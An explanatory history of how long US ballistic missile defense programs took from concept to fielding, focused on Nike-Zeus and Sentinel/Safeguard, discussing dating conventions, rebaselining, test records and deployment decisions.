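# How long US ballistic missile defense programs took from concept to fielding

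## What counts as the start and the end of a missile defense program?

Ballistic missile defense means destroying a ballistic missile, or the warhead it carries, in flight. It requires sensors to find and follow the missile, interceptors to destroy it, and control systems to link the two. *The Evolution of Homeland Missile Defense*, a history from the Washington think tank CSIS, traces the first US military programs for missile defense to 1946. In 1955 the Army commissioned the study that led to Nike-Zeus, its first attempt at a system to protect American cities.

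Nike-Zeus was never deployed, but its descendant Safeguard was, for a few months in the 1970s. Three later systems are still in service. Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) defends the country against a small number of intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs, with ranges above about 5,500 km). Terminal High Altitude Area Defense (THAAD) is a mobile Army system against shorter-range missiles, and Aegis ballistic missile defense gives Navy cruisers and destroyers a similar capability. How long each program took depends on which events count as its start and end, and for some the choice changes the answer by several years.

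The length of that interval matters because missile defenses can affect nuclear deterrence. A country refrains from a nuclear first strike partly because it expects retaliation, and a defense that could stop the retaliating missiles would weaken that expectation. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote this reasoning into the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited each side to two defensive sites, later reduced to one. Some defenses may instead strengthen deterrence. Safeguard defended missile silos, which protected the ability to retaliate, and the planners of President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative in the 1980s intended its first phase to disrupt the timing of a Soviet attack.

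A rival has until a missile defense system works to respond, whether by building more missiles, adding decoys or negotiating. It has far more time to do so if an advance takes twenty years to become a working defense than if it takes three. How long this takes became a practical question in May 2025, when President Trump announced that Golden Dome, a much more ambitious shield, would be operational before the end of his term at a cost of $175 billion, as Science News reported in *Trump’s ‘Golden Dome’ plan has a major obstacle*. AI is another reason to ask how long development takes, because it might speed up parts of the engineering.

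### What a defense has to do

A ballistic missile flies under power only at the beginning. After that it coasts, much as a thrown ball does, and a long-range missile does most of its coasting in space. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, gives approximate durations in GAO's *Missile Defense* (2024):

- In the boost phase the rocket motors burn for about 1 to 5 minutes.
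- In the midcourse phase the missile coasts for up to 20 minutes.
- In the terminal phase it comes down on its target in less than 5 minutes.

Other sources give different figures. An older page from the Missile Defense Agency (MDA), the Pentagon agency that develops most of these systems, lists the boost phase as 3 to 5 minutes, and Defense One describes the terminal phase as the final minute or so, after the missile re-enters the atmosphere. Some of the difference is probably due to range, since a short-range missile burns out sooner than an ICBM.

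The Missile Defense Agency's *A System of Elements* describes the advantages and drawbacks of intercepting a missile in each phase of flight. During boost, the bright, hot exhaust makes the missile easy to see, and it may not yet have released any decoys. But the interceptor has to be close to the launch site, which is usually deep inside hostile territory, so boost-phase proposals often put the interceptors in orbit. Midcourse gives the defender the most time and several chances to shoot, but decoys work best then because a light balloon and a heavy warhead travel together in a vacuum. In the terminal phase, the atmosphere helps by slowing light objects more than heavy ones, but little time remains and the defender can't try again after a miss.

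Whatever the phase, the work follows much the same sequence. CSIS breaks it into eight steps:

1. Detection: a sensor registers that a missile has left the ground.
2. Classification: operators estimate what kind of missile it is.
3. Tracking: radars and other sensors build up a history of its position.
4. Discrimination: sensors pick out the warhead from the decoys and debris around it.
5. Fire control: computers combine the data, manage the launch of the interceptor and send it targeting information.
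6. Divert: the kill vehicle, the part of the interceptor that separates from the rocket, corrects its own course with small thrusters.
7. Intercept: the interceptor destroys the target.
8. Kill assessment: sensors judge whether it worked, in case there is time to fire again.

A missile defense needs radars, satellites and communications as well as an interceptor that can hit a target. These parts are developed on separate schedules, and the system is ready only when the slowest is finished. Discrimination, which means telling a warhead from other objects, has been a persistent problem since the 1955 study singled it out. Two tests of an experimental interceptor called ERIS show why a successful test needs careful interpretation. In January 1991 it hit its target, but the test did not require discrimination. In March 1992 the test added a second object, and the kill vehicle correctly distinguished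 the two by temperature but then missed.

### Nuclear warheads and direct hits

In a pamphlet, the Missile Defense Agency (2013) divides the history of US missile defense into an era of nuclear-armed interceptors and a later era of hit-to-kill interceptors, which carry no explosive charge and destroy a warhead by colliding with it.

A nuclear interceptor can destroy a warhead without hitting it. In space there is no air to carry a blast wave, so the explosion does its damage mainly through neutrons, which penetrate the incoming warhead and heat it until it melts. The interceptor must still get close. The 1955 study found that the permissible miss was small even with a nuclear charge, and that a bigger bomb did not help much. The explosion also ionizes the upper atmosphere, which blocks radar. Safeguard had this problem in its worst form, because its own warheads would have blinded its radars.

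Hit-to-kill interceptors, which destroy a warhead by colliding with it, avoid all of that but demand far more precision. An Army Air Forces study listed the idea among the possibilities in December 1945, but guidance, sensors and computers were nowhere near good enough. The Army first achieved such a collision in space in June 1984, with the Homing Overlay Experiment, after three failures the year before. The kill vehicle unfolded a 13-foot net of metal spokes to improve its chances, and the testers had heated the dummy warhead before launch so that the infrared sensor could find it more easily. GAO later called this reasonable for an early demonstration, which seems fair, though it was some way from a weapon. The United States did not field a homeland interceptor that works by collision until twenty years later.

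So did hit-to-kill homeland defense take sixty years, or twenty, or fewer? All of these are defensible, and they measure different things.

### Five dates and a marker

Five events can be looked for in the record of any program, whatever the era.

| Date | The event that sets it |
|---|---|
| Concept date | The first funded study of the system starts |
| Development start | The program formally begins, or the government awards its main development contract |
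| Deployment decision | A president or defense secretary orders the system into the field |
| First fielding | The first equipment reaches an operational site or unit |
| Operational capability | The military declares the system, or a first part of it, ready for use |

GMD's timeline depends heavily on the chosen start date. The program reached limited operations in September 2004, under two years after President Bush's fielding order of December 2002 but about eight years after the Clinton administration's 1996 plan to develop and then deploy a national system.

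Of the five dates, the concept date is the most open to interpretation. Almost every program grew out of earlier work, and GMD's origins could be traced to the Army's collision experiments of the 1970s or earlier. Using the first study of the system itself as the concept date keeps programs comparable, but it leaves out the years of research that made the system possible, so it understates how long it takes to get from an idea to a weapon. That bias matters for anyone trying to predict what follows a new technical advance.

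The start of development is not much firmer. GAO's 2024 report dates GMD's development from 2002, the year MDA was created. That date is correct for the agency and the name but misleading for the hardware, because a kill vehicle from the same line of work had already hit a target in space in October 1999.

Official terms for the end point vary. The Missile Defense Agency's chronology lists the "activation" of a THAAD battery, an "early capability declaration" for it, the "initial fielding" of a radar in Alaska, and, for a land-based Aegis site in Romania, a "technical capability declaration" followed by acceptance by its military users. Some of these terms mean that equipment has arrived and others that someone has judged it usable, so mixing them can lengthen or shorten a program's timeline by a year or more. Even GMD's September 2004 date is open to argument, because GAO's *Defense Acquisitions*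 audit of the agency's 2004 work, published in March 2005, still described the Pentagon as "on the verge of activating" the system.

A sixth event, the first successful intercept, is a useful marker because its place in the order varies. It may come well before the deployment decision, or the first test against the kind of missile the system is meant to stop may come long after fielding. The definition of a successful intercept also changed between the two eras. In 1962, Nike-Zeus was credited with its first intercept of an ICBM because it passed close enough that a nuclear warhead, had it carried one, would have destroyed the target. In 1984, the Army required the interceptor to hit the target.

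Published averages often use yet another interval. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a federally funded research center, studied 38 programs in 2019, including satellites, strategic systems and kill vehicles. The mean time from authorization to proceed to the first intercept or readiness for a first launch was about seven years, with a standard deviation of about one year. This interval excludes the concept work before it and the fielding after it, so the average does not measure the full time needed to build a missile defense.

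### How a late program can look early

Every major Pentagon program has a baseline, an approved set of goals for cost, performance and schedule, including the projected date of operational capability. If a program can no longer meet those goals, officials may "rebaseline" it by approving new ones. They then measure delay against the new date.

Suppose a program's managers promise an interceptor for 2010. Development goes badly, and in 2009 officials approve a baseline with a date of 2014. If the interceptor arrives in 2013, it is a year ahead of the official schedule but three years later than originally promised.

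This need not be dishonest. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2005), a study of rebaselining across the Pentagon, accepted that managers need realistic goals when the old ones have become unachievable. It objected that a new baseline resets measured growth to zero, and that Congress then saw only the growth since the latest baseline. For example, the Pentagon reported that the F/A-22 fighter's unit cost had fallen by 0.33 percent in the four months since its latest rebaseline, but the cost had risen by 72 percent over 143 months. Of the 81 programs that the Pentagon reported on in 2003, 49 had been rebaselined more than once. The SM-2 Block IV, a missile that the Navy later adapted for terminal defense, was rebaselined 11 times between 1993 and 1999.

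Missile defense programs have been, if anything, harder to track than other Pentagon programs. GAO's March 2006 *Defense Acquisitions* audit noted that MDA had unusual freedom to change its own goals. In 2009 GAO noted that resetting the baseline had "positively affected" that year's schedule figures for the program that supplies test targets. By July 2010 the baseline for GMD was so unstable that GAO left the program's cost and schedule data out of its analysis in that year's *Defense Acquisitions*.

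In February 2022, GAO's *Missile Defense* audit found that MDA was still comparing a program's cost with its newest baseline instead of the original. MDA had revised the baselines of three of the seven programs that GAO checked. For one Aegis software upgrade, MDA reported a $664 million rise in development costs, while GAO pieced together three separate baselines and arrived at $1.5 billion. Congress responded that December, and the United States Code, under *Acquisition accountability reports on the ballistic missile defense system* (2022), now defines the "original acquisition baseline" as the first one, before any revision, and requires the agency to report changes against it.

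The safest way to measure how long a program took is to ignore its baselines and count the years between events that actually happened. The first baseline is still useful as a record of what the program's managers believed at the outset.

### Fielded, and shown to work

The word "fielded" describes where equipment is, not how well it performs. In missile defense, equipment can be in place years before it performs as intended, partly because of concurrency, the practice of overlapping development with production or deployment to save time.

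GMD began limited operations in 2004, started testing interceptors in their operational configuration in 2006, and first intercepted an ICBM target in 2017. In 2021, MDA announced the initial fielding of a radar in Alaska that did not track a live target representing an ICBM until 2025. Known faults can also remain as more hardware is fielded. GAO found that GMD had put the production of new interceptors ahead of repairing those already deployed. In May 2017, GAO judged that the system-wide capabilities MDA had delivered in the previous fiscal year would probably not provide the robust defense MDA had planned.

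Some physicists are harsher. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome*, the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) projects that within the next 15 years the present midcourse system will cope with at most the simplest attacks by a few unsophisticated missiles. The two sources are not independent, since Laura Grego, a co-chair of the panel that produced the Society's report, also works with the Union.

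Combat has provided evidence about shorter-range systems that tests cannot. The United Arab Emirates used THAAD to intercept Houthi ballistic missiles in January 2022, and the Navy's SM-3 interceptor was first used in combat in 2024, against an Iranian attack on Israel. GMD has never been used in combat because nobody has launched an ICBM at the United States. Safety and cost limit how much flight tests can establish, so the case that GMD works rests heavily on simulation.

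## Why was Nike-Zeus never deployed?

Nike-Zeus grew out of an 18-month study that the Army commissioned from Bell Laboratories in March 1955 on how to defend the United States against the aircraft and missiles of the 1960s. Aircraft were the first priority until June, when concern about Soviet ICBMs led the Army to put missiles first. Many scientists doubted that anything could intercept a warhead moving at 24,000 feet (7.3 km) per second, so Bell's engineers ran about 50,000 simulated intercepts on an analog computer. According to *History of ABM Development*, the engineers' account of the project, few people seriously challenged the accuracy of interception after that. The engineers had no comparable answer to the problem of decoys, which they had raised in the same study.

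Development has three possible start dates, all within four months. The Ballistic Missile Defense Systems Command's *Chronology of the Development of Ballistic Missile Defense* (1970), the Army's official record, dates the start of "actual development work" to December 1, 1956, with an extension of the study contract. The Army awarded the main development contract and named the system in February 1957. NORAD (1962), the joint US-Canadian air defense command, counted from March 14, 1957, when the Army formally established the project.

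The Air Force also wanted the mission. In November 1955 it hired three contractors, including Western Electric, to study defense against ICBMs. Bell was now working for both services, and each presented the same Bell design to Pentagon committees. Defense Secretary Neil McElroy settled the contest in January 1958 by giving the Army the interceptor and limiting the Air Force to radars. The National Security Council gave Zeus the highest national priority the same month, but Zeus still had no production order.

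### One radar for each target

Zeus steered its interceptors from the ground. Bell rejected a homing missile because the interceptor and warhead would approach each other at more than five miles per second, and no seeker of the time could pick up so small an object far enough away. The designers chose to intercept near the end of the ICBM's flight, and they described the sequence in *NIKE-ZEUS System*, a technical chapter of the same history:

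1. A rotating acquisition radar swept the whole sky every six seconds, and its computers predicted where each object would land.
2. A discrimination radar examined each threatening cloud of objects and ranked them by how likely they were to be warheads.
3. A target-track radar locked onto one chosen object with a beam 0.6 degrees wide.
4. A missile-track radar followed one interceptor, sending it steering orders and finally the command to detonate.

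The interceptor was a three-stage rocket, 50 feet long, that could carry a nuclear warhead of about 400 pounds. It could reach targets 75 nautical miles (140 km) away and 500,000 feet (150 km) up, well above the atmosphere.

Each target-track radar was a 22-foot dish on a mount weighing about 150,000 pounds. Hydraulic motors turned it to follow a target, and it could follow only one at a time. A phased-array radar, which steers its beam electronically, could have followed many, but Bell did not get authority to design one until June 1961.

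Figures in the Department of Defense's *Program for Deployment of Nike Zeus* (1961), a draft from Defense Secretary Robert McNamara to President Kennedy, show the effect on firepower. A battery would have had 96 interceptors, 12 missile-track radars and 6 target-track radars. It could engage six warheads every 25 seconds, normally with two interceptors each, which works out to about 14 warheads a minute.

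If a city had two such batteries and 20 warheads arrived within the same 25 seconds, the 12 target-track radars could track only 12 of them. The other eight would get through even if every interceptor worked, and 168 of the city's 192 interceptors would still be in their launch cells. Stopping all 20 would have required more radars, which made up most of the system's cost.

Decoys made the shortage much worse, because the battery had to launch its interceptors before the atmosphere could separate light objects from heavy ones. An interceptor took 25 seconds to reach a target 20 nautical miles out, and a warhead covered about 100 nautical miles in that time. The battery therefore had to launch while the warhead was still at least 120 nautical miles away and between 180,000 and 380,000 feet up (55 to 115 km), where the air is very thin. The Pentagon expected that decoys weighing less than 2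 percent as much as a warhead could escape identification down to 200,000 feet. For the Atlas, an American ICBM with a 3,000-pound nose cone, that means less than 60 pounds each. The battery could either fire at everything or fire a few interceptors and hope to redirect them later. Waiting until the last moment to fire also cut the range from 75 nautical miles to about 20, so a battery could defend a circle only about 10 miles in radius.

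The Pentagon's analysts had no information about Soviet decoys, so they estimated how Zeus would perform against American missiles. They thought an Atlas with a 250-pound pod of decoys might draw 12 interceptors, which would tie up every missile-track radar in a battery. If the radars also mistook fragments of the Atlas's spent fuel tank for warheads, the number of interceptors would at least double, and stopping one Atlas would take two batteries and probably four or more. McNamara's plan provided 12 batteries for six cities, or two per city. The analysts were highly confident, however, that Zeus could filter out the tank fragments if nobody jammed the discrimination radar.

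Like Safeguard after it, Zeus could have blinded its own radars with its nuclear explosions. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, pointed out that an enemy could also blind them this way on purpose (Missile Defense Agency, *Nike Zeus*, 2009). Bell proposed doubling the acquisition radar's frequency to 1,000 MHz, because the signal loss falls with the square of the frequency, but that version was never built.

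### Thirteen tests at Kwajalein

The early missiles broke up seconds after reaching top speed. Cameras showed what looked like a fire, so the engineers shielded the hydraulic system, but the next missiles broke up too. The engineers found the cause only after collecting pieces from the New Mexico desert: air friction had cut through the steel shafts of the control fins. The Army also took time to find a place to test the whole system. Britain refused the use of Barbuda in 1958, and the Army settled on Kwajalein, an atoll in the Marshall Islands, where it could shoot at ICBMs launched from California.

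Between June 26, 1962 and November 14, 1963, Zeus attempted 13 intercepts of Atlas and Titan missiles there. Bell counted nine successes, three partial successes and one failure. The failure was the first test, in which the radar lost the warhead among fragments of the Atlas's tank and the interceptor also malfunctioned.

Instead of a nuclear warhead, each interceptor carried a small charge that marked where the warhead would have exploded, and the testers measured the distance from that point to the target. To avoid suspicion about relying on Zeus's own measurements, they got an independent reading from a radio transmitter in the ICBM's nose cone and a receiver in the interceptor. On July 19, 1962, the interceptor lost hydraulic power in the last ten seconds and missed by 2 km. The U.S. Army's *A Majestic Bullseye* calls that a lethal distance, and the Army's chronology lists the test as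 the first successful intercept of an ICBM. Bell counted it as a partial success and the December 12 test as the first full success. On December 22, an interceptor came within 200 meters of an Atlas target accompanied by two decoys.

The tests therefore showed that the radars and computers could bring an interceptor close to an ICBM, which many scientists had thought impossible in 1956. They left out most of what worried the critics:

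- Each test involved one ICBM, so none of them came near the limit on simultaneous targets.
- There were no nuclear explosions to black out the radars.
- The discrimination radar was at Kwajalein, but the Army's chronology lists its first complete performance there, from accepting a cloud to picking out the warhead and handing it over, in June 1964, seven months after the last of the 13 tests.
- Zeus was supposed to fire two interceptors at each target. In both salvos of December 1962 the second missile failed, and the first fully successful salvo came in January 1965, against a simulated target.

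Nike-Zeus's effectiveness depended heavily on the reliability of its interceptors. *Limited Deployment, NIKE-ZEUS*, by the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky (1961), summarized the views of a panel of presidential science advisers, who had considered 24 interceptors facing 12 ICBMs that arrive together. They found that if each interceptor is 80 percent reliable, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one ICBM gets through. The figure follows from firing two interceptors at each ICBM. Both fail 4 percent of the time, so the chance of stopping all 12 ICBMs is 0.96 to the twelfth power, or about 61 percent.

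Bell's records suggest that 80 percent was too high. Of 52 interceptors in system tests of all kinds at Kwajalein, 28 were full successes, 7 were partial successes, 12 failed and 5 did not count as tests. Full successes made up 60 percent of the 47 that counted, and at that rate the chance of a leak rises to 88 percent. Production missiles would probably have done better than these development models.

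### The argument over building it anyway

The Army wanted to begin production before it had finished testing. The dates that the Army and the Pentagon gave for the first working batteries moved as follows:

| When proposed | Proposal | First batteries ready |
|---|---|---|
| October 1956 | Bell's study, with maximum funding | Late 1962 |
| October 1957 | Army plan to overlap production with testing | End of 1961 |
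| December 1958 | Army estimate if production money did not arrive | June 1964 |
| September 1961 | McNamara's plan for 12 batteries | 1965 |
| Late 1962 | Army plan for 16 improved batteries | 1967 |

After 1957, the planned deployment date for Nike-Zeus slipped by more than five years, always remaining four to six years away. Much of the delay came from a lack of funding. The 1957 plan assumed funds by January 1958 that did not come, and in 1959 the Budget Bureau and the defense secretary's office withheld $137 million meant for production preparations.

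Supporters of early deployment argued that an imperfect defense was better than none. *Nike Zeus Risks* (1958) assumed that the Soviet Union would have 300 ICBMs aimed at American bomber forces by mid-1963, and judged the risk of delay far greater than the money at stake. In November 1960 an Army committee recommended building four batteries a year without waiting for the Kwajalein tests. It expected this to save one to two years and to show the Army how to build and operate such a system. In January 1961 the Army produced a plan for 70 batteries over eight years, at $8 billion.

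*Memorandum From the President's Military Representative (Taylor) to President Kennedy* makes the most direct case for deploying Zeus. General Maxwell Taylor, who had sought the missile defense mission for the Army as its chief of staff, argued that Zeus was the only system in sight before 1970 that might intercept ICBMs over cities. He wrote that improvements could go into later batteries, and that waiting for the ultimate system would leave the country "permanently undefended."

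McNamara at first agreed to a limited version. On September 22, 1961 he approved a deployment which, by NORAD's account and his own draft, covered six cities, though the Army's chronology gives twelve metropolitan areas over two phases. In the draft he conceded that a purely technical appraisal would not support the decision. His reasons were strategic, and the science advisers' panel answered them one by one in October:

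- **Soviet mistakes.** McNamara noted that American warheads had turned out to be vulnerable to nuclear bursts at surprisingly long distances, and that Soviet missiles might have hidden weaknesses of their own. The panel replied that Zeus's problem was the number of targets it could handle, so a larger kill radius would not do much for it.
- **Diverted forces.** Soviet planners would have to spend missiles on penetrating the defense. The panel expected them to do so for much less than Zeus would cost, leaving the Soviet Union with a larger missile force.
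- **Small powers and accidents.** A country with a few simple missiles could threaten the seventh city. For accidental launches the panel saw some merit in defending Washington quickly, but this did not require 12 batteries over six years.

*Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy, November 13* (1961) gave Kennedy a wider set of objections. Despite its title, it refers to Taylor in the third person and summarizes several advisers' opinions. Some of them doubted that the government could stop at six cities and expected pressure for the full 70-battery program, which by then would cost about $15 billion. They also thought the Soviet Union would overcome Zeus before the Army could deploy it. According to NORAD, the refusal came that month, apparently from Kennedy himself.

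The Army tried again the next year with an improved Zeus. In *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* (late 1962), McNamara preferred to develop only Nike-X, a new design with phased-array radars and a fast short-range interceptor. The heads of the Army and Navy supported the Army's plan, as did Taylor, by then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, but the Air Force chief opposed a decision to deploy. On January 5, 1963, McNamara ruled out deploying the existing Zeus and redirected the work to Nike-X. Senator Strom Thurmond tried to revive Zeus that April, but the Senate rejected the idea after its first closed session in twenty years.

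### Engineering time or a faster threat?

The Army could not have met the earliest deployment dates because the engineering took too long. To have three batteries working by the end of 1961, it would have needed to mass-produce a missile that first flew under guidance in December 1960 and a radar that first tracked an ICBM in May 1961.

The pace of testing does not explain the 1963 decision not to deploy Zeus. Bell's 1957 plan allowed six years to reach tests against real ICBMs, and Zeus achieved its first full success in slightly less. McNamara had told Congress in February 1962 that the Kwajalein tests would resolve none of the system's main problems, and that his refusal to request production money did not depend on their results.

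The difference in lead times is a better explanation. The Department of Defense expected the first battery 48 months after the order and allowed two years to install all the equipment, which is probably where the panel's figure of six years came from. The Soviet Union would learn of the plan almost at once. McNamara judged that adding decoys to a missile took less time than altering a defense to cope with them. In late 1962, he also estimated that the American decoy program would cost less than a fifth as much as a missile defense.

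Soviet missiles were expected to improve beyond what Zeus could stop, but this was largely a forecast. The panel admitted that it had no intelligence on Soviet decoys, and the Pentagon accepted that Zeus would work against missiles without them. Bell had described the decoy problem in December 1955, before anyone had flown an ICBM, and then spent years on radars that could each follow only one target. Cost and the fear of upsetting deterrence also counted against deployment, and might have stopped a better system. But a defense that takes four to six years to field has to be good enough for the attack expected at the end of that time, and by the Pentagon's own analysis Zeus was adequate only against the missiles of 1961.

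The Nike-Zeus concept dates from March 1955, and development began in February 1957. Deployment was approved in September 1961, but the administration reversed the approval within four months. Nike-Zeus first intercepted an ICBM in July or December 1962 and was cancelled in January 1963, without ever being fielded or becoming operational.

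## How long did Sentinel and Safeguard take to put one site into service?

The Army put a single Safeguard missile defense site into service near Grand Forks, North Dakota, in April 1975, six years after President Nixon announced the program and twenty years after Bell Laboratories began the study that led to Nike-Zeus. Most of the hardware came from Nike-X, the research program that replaced Zeus in January 1963.

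### What Nike-X changed

Zeus could not follow many targets at once, and its interceptors had to launch before the atmosphere could separate decoys from warheads. *Nike-X System*, a chapter of the Bell engineers' history, describes a series of studies and experiments on these problems, not a single fixed design.

The new radars were phased arrays. Each had a fixed face covered with thousands of small antenna elements, and a computer adjusted the timing of the signal at each element so that the waves reinforced one another in one direction. Changing direction took microseconds, so one radar could search the sky and follow many targets in turn. Bell built the first large one at White Sands, New Mexico. Any design fault in an element repeats across the whole array, and unreliable amplifier tubes there forced a costly replacement program.

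That radar's successor, meant for big cities, cost too much to deploy. The final system used two other radars. The Missile Site Radar tracked warheads and guided interceptors at close range. The Perimeter Acquisition Radar searched for ICBMs coming from the north at long range, to give the interceptors more time. Designers first planned it for VHF but moved to a higher frequency because nuclear explosions would have blinded a VHF radar too easily.

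Sprint was a short-range interceptor that typically reached a warhead at 40,000 feet (12 km), 10 nautical miles away, after about 10 seconds of flight. The defenders could therefore wait to fire until the air had slowed decoys and other light objects. Sprint accelerated so hard that its skin became hotter than a welding torch's flame, its engineers said in *History of ABM Development*. But each Sprint site protected only a small area.

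The long-range Spartan defended a much larger area. It was a Zeus with bigger motors, a range of about 300 nautical miles instead of 75, and a payload of 2,900 pounds, compared with Zeus's 400-pound warhead. It worked above the atmosphere, where its designers hoped to overcome decoys by exploding two or more large warheads together to destroy everything in a wide volume of space.

The system required computers that did not yet exist. Bell estimated that it might need 30 million calculations per second, more than any single processor could do, so the engineers linked up to ten processors, each running about 1.5 million instructions per second. Many outside experts doubted that the combined speed would grow in proportion to the number of processors, but in the final measurements it did, up to eight processors.

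Nike-X offered two kinds of defense. Sprint could protect a small area even against an attack with decoys, and Spartan could protect the whole country if the attack had no decoys. Neither could protect the whole country against the Soviet Union at a price McNamara would accept.

### Sentinel and the sites near cities

McNamara still opposed a large deployment in 1967, but President Johnson overruled him. *The Rise and Fall of Safeguard* (Spinardi, 2010), a history based on the Nixon archives, attributes the decision largely to Johnson's fear that Republicans would accuse him in the 1968 election of allowing an "ABM gap". China's first hydrogen bomb test, in June 1967, gave the deployment a limited purpose. On September 18, McNamara announced a thin defense against the few simple missiles that China might have in the 1970s. Bell's planners had assumed that until 1980 each Chinese missile would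 carry one large, unconcealed warhead.

The system, which the Army named Sentinel, came from a six-month study. According to *Sentinel System*, another chapter of the Bell history, the study was limited to systems that would cost no more than $5 billion and begin operating within 54 months of a decision to deploy. Only Nike-X equipment could meet the time limit. The plan called for 6 long-range radars, 17 Missile Site Radars, 480 Spartans and 220 Sprints. The first site, at Boston, was due in October 1972 and the last in October 1974, according to the U.S. Army Center of Military History's *Department of the Army Historical Summary, FY 1969* (1973).

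In November 1967, the Pentagon announced the first ten areas. *Stopping Sentinel*, an account of the opposition to the system, notes that eight were near major cities and that the proposed Seattle site was inside the city limits. This was odd, because Spartan missiles could defend a city from far outside it. The officials then in charge, including Deputy Defense Secretary Paul Nitze, probably wanted to keep open the option of a larger system, whose Sprint missiles would have to be close to whatever they defended.

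The Army chose to put the Boston site's long-range radar in North Andover, 22 miles north of the city, and its missiles at a National Guard camp. Construction and protests both began late in 1968. Scientists warned that the sites would draw Soviet warheads to nearby cities, and residents feared that the interceptors' nuclear warheads might explode by accident. Congress had for years voted for missile defense money that the administration left unspent, but now a coalition against the system formed among its members.

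On February 6, 1969, two weeks after Nixon took office, Defense Secretary Melvin Laird stopped all land purchases and construction. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, later wrote that the purpose was "to pull the teeth of public criticism." Research and development continued.

### Safeguard and the missile silos

Nixon announced Safeguard on March 14, 1969. It kept Sentinel's radars, missiles and computers, but their main task was now to protect Minuteman ICBM silos from a Soviet attack. Defending the population against a Chinese attack or an accidental launch came second. The plan called for up to twelve sites, most away from cities. The first two were at Minuteman fields near Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana and Grand Forks in North Dakota.

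Silos are easier to defend than cities. A defender can ignore warheads that will miss the silos and hold Sprint interceptors until the atmosphere strips away decoys, and the defense succeeds if enough missiles survive to retaliate. But Sentinel's designers had expected only a handful of Chinese warheads, so they gave each site a single Missile Site Radar. A Soviet attack could disable a whole site by destroying that radar first. The Army asked for two radars per site, and the administration refused.

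The administration knew about these weaknesses. Kissinger reported to Nixon that, according to one Army analysis, the first two sites would save only 20 Minuteman missiles from an all-out attack. In April 1970, Bell warned that the system would meet its specifications but contribute very little to its military missions. Supporters within the government also disagreed about the system's purpose. Some wanted it to protect only the silos, while others saw it as a first step toward defending cities against the Soviet Union.

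The Senate came close to stopping Safeguard. In March 1969, a White House adviser estimated that the plan would lose 58 to 42. Nixon lobbied hard, and on August 6 the key vote tied 50 to 50. Vice President Spiro Agnew broke the tie in the program's favor. *The First ABM Site in the Free World*, a timeline from the Army's missile defense command, gives the margin as two votes, probably because the Senate voted on more than one amendment that day.

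### From twelve sites to one

Congress never approved most of the plan. In January 1970, Nixon asked for a third site, at Whiteman Air Force Base in Missouri, and preparatory work at five more. According to *Safeguard System*, also from the Bell history, Whiteman was approved in March 1971 but lost that approval a year later.

Negotiations with the Soviet Union removed the rest. In April 1970 the American delegation offered to limit each side to one site around its capital. The Soviet side accepted promptly because it already had a system around Moscow. The United States had no system around Washington and no money from Congress to build one, so the administration spent the next two years trying to replace its offer. In January 1971 Kissinger complained that the government was "justifying a missile defense which won't work" while negotiating for one it did not want.

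The ABM Treaty of May 26, 1972 allowed each country two sites, one for its capital and one for an ICBM field. According to CSIS, the other main limits were 100 interceptors, all within a radius of 150 km. The United States halted construction at Malmstrom and Congress declined to pay for a Washington site, leaving only Grand Forks. A protocol signed in 1974 reduced the limit to one site each, the number each country already had.

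Nixon later described Safeguard as a bargaining chip. Spinardi found no definitive evidence in the archives but doubts that this was its only purpose, because Nixon pushed hardest for population defense, the part Congress liked least.

### Seventy missions at Kwajalein

While the politicians argued, Bell tested a prototype on Meck Island in the Kwajalein Atoll, firing at ICBMs from California and at shorter-range Polaris missiles. A Spartan first intercepted an ICBM in August 1970, and a Sprint intercepted a live target that December. *Safeguard System Evaluation*, the Bell chapter on testing, gives these totals:

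| Test series | Missions | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-1, from April 1970, to prove the concept | 17 | 12 | 5 |
| M-2, from August 1971, to evaluate the final system | 53 | 46 | 7 |
| Total | 70 | 58 | 12 |

Bell attributed four failures to the targets, three to Sprint, three to Spartan, one to computer hardware and one to an error in classifying a target. Seven of the eight tests whose failure it blamed on Safeguard itself succeeded on a second attempt.

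The overall success rate of 83 percent is not an intercept rate, because some missions only tested the radar and others used a fixed point in space as the "target". The Sprint figures are closer to one. Lang (2015), in *SMDC History*, an Army historian's series, counts 34 Sprint tests at Kwajalein, all of them attempts to intercept a live or simulated target, with 32 successes. The first lasted less than a second because a false launch signal made the radar point its beams in the wrong place, and the safety system destroyed the missile. Lang's count implies two failures, while Bell blamed three on Sprint, so the two must have used slightly different rules.

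As with Zeus, an interceptor only had to come close enough for its nuclear warhead to work. Bell's contract awarded bonus points for accuracy, measured as the distance between the interceptor and its aiming point at the command to explode. Bell earned all of those points in one year and 65 percent of them in another.

Even so, this was a far more thorough program than the 13 Zeus intercept attempts, and it included salvos and launches from a second island. The gaps were in the conditions that mattered most in a real attack:

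- Meck had no long-range radar, so the testers fed in substitute data. The first such radar was the operational one in North Dakota, which SMDC records as first tracking live targets in January 1975.
- Meck's computer had three processors, against ten at the real site, and the testers deliberately kept debris around the targets to a minimum.
- No test involved nuclear explosions or more than a few targets, so none of them showed how the system would plan a battle.

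Bell tested the rest by simulation, at a center in New Jersey where one set of computers generated an imaginary attack and another ran the defense against it. The original plan called for about 12 basic tests, then 25 harder ones meant to find the system's breaking point. In 1973, with only one site left to defend, the program cut this to eight tests at ordinary levels of attack.

Bell concluded that Safeguard met its requirements, and there is little reason to doubt that. The more serious criticism, which Bell shared, was that the requirements were based on too small an attack.

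### On time, by the last schedule

Safeguard is known for keeping to its schedule. The contractors handed over the Grand Forks site three days before the deadline of October 1, 1974. The site reached its first operational capability, with 28 Sprints and 8 Spartans, in April 1975, about when the schedule required. Lang (2017), in *SMDC History*, dates full capability, with 100 interceptors, to September 28, 1975, also three days early. The U.S. Army Center of Military History's *Department of the Army Historical Summary, FY 1976* (1977) gives October 1, which met "to the day" a goal set four years before.

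Those goals date from the early 1970s, however, and there were earlier ones:

| Goal | Date for the first site |
|---|---|
| 54 months after the 1967 decision | March 1972 |
| Sentinel's Boston site | October 1972 |
| Safeguard schedule, equipment ready | October 1974 |
| Safeguard schedule, first operational capability | April 1975 |

The first site began operating three years after the 1967 limit. Nobody hid the delay, since the program had a new name, purpose and location, but the effect on its record was the same as rebaselining. The later schedule was probably also easier to keep because the work shrank from twelve sites to one.

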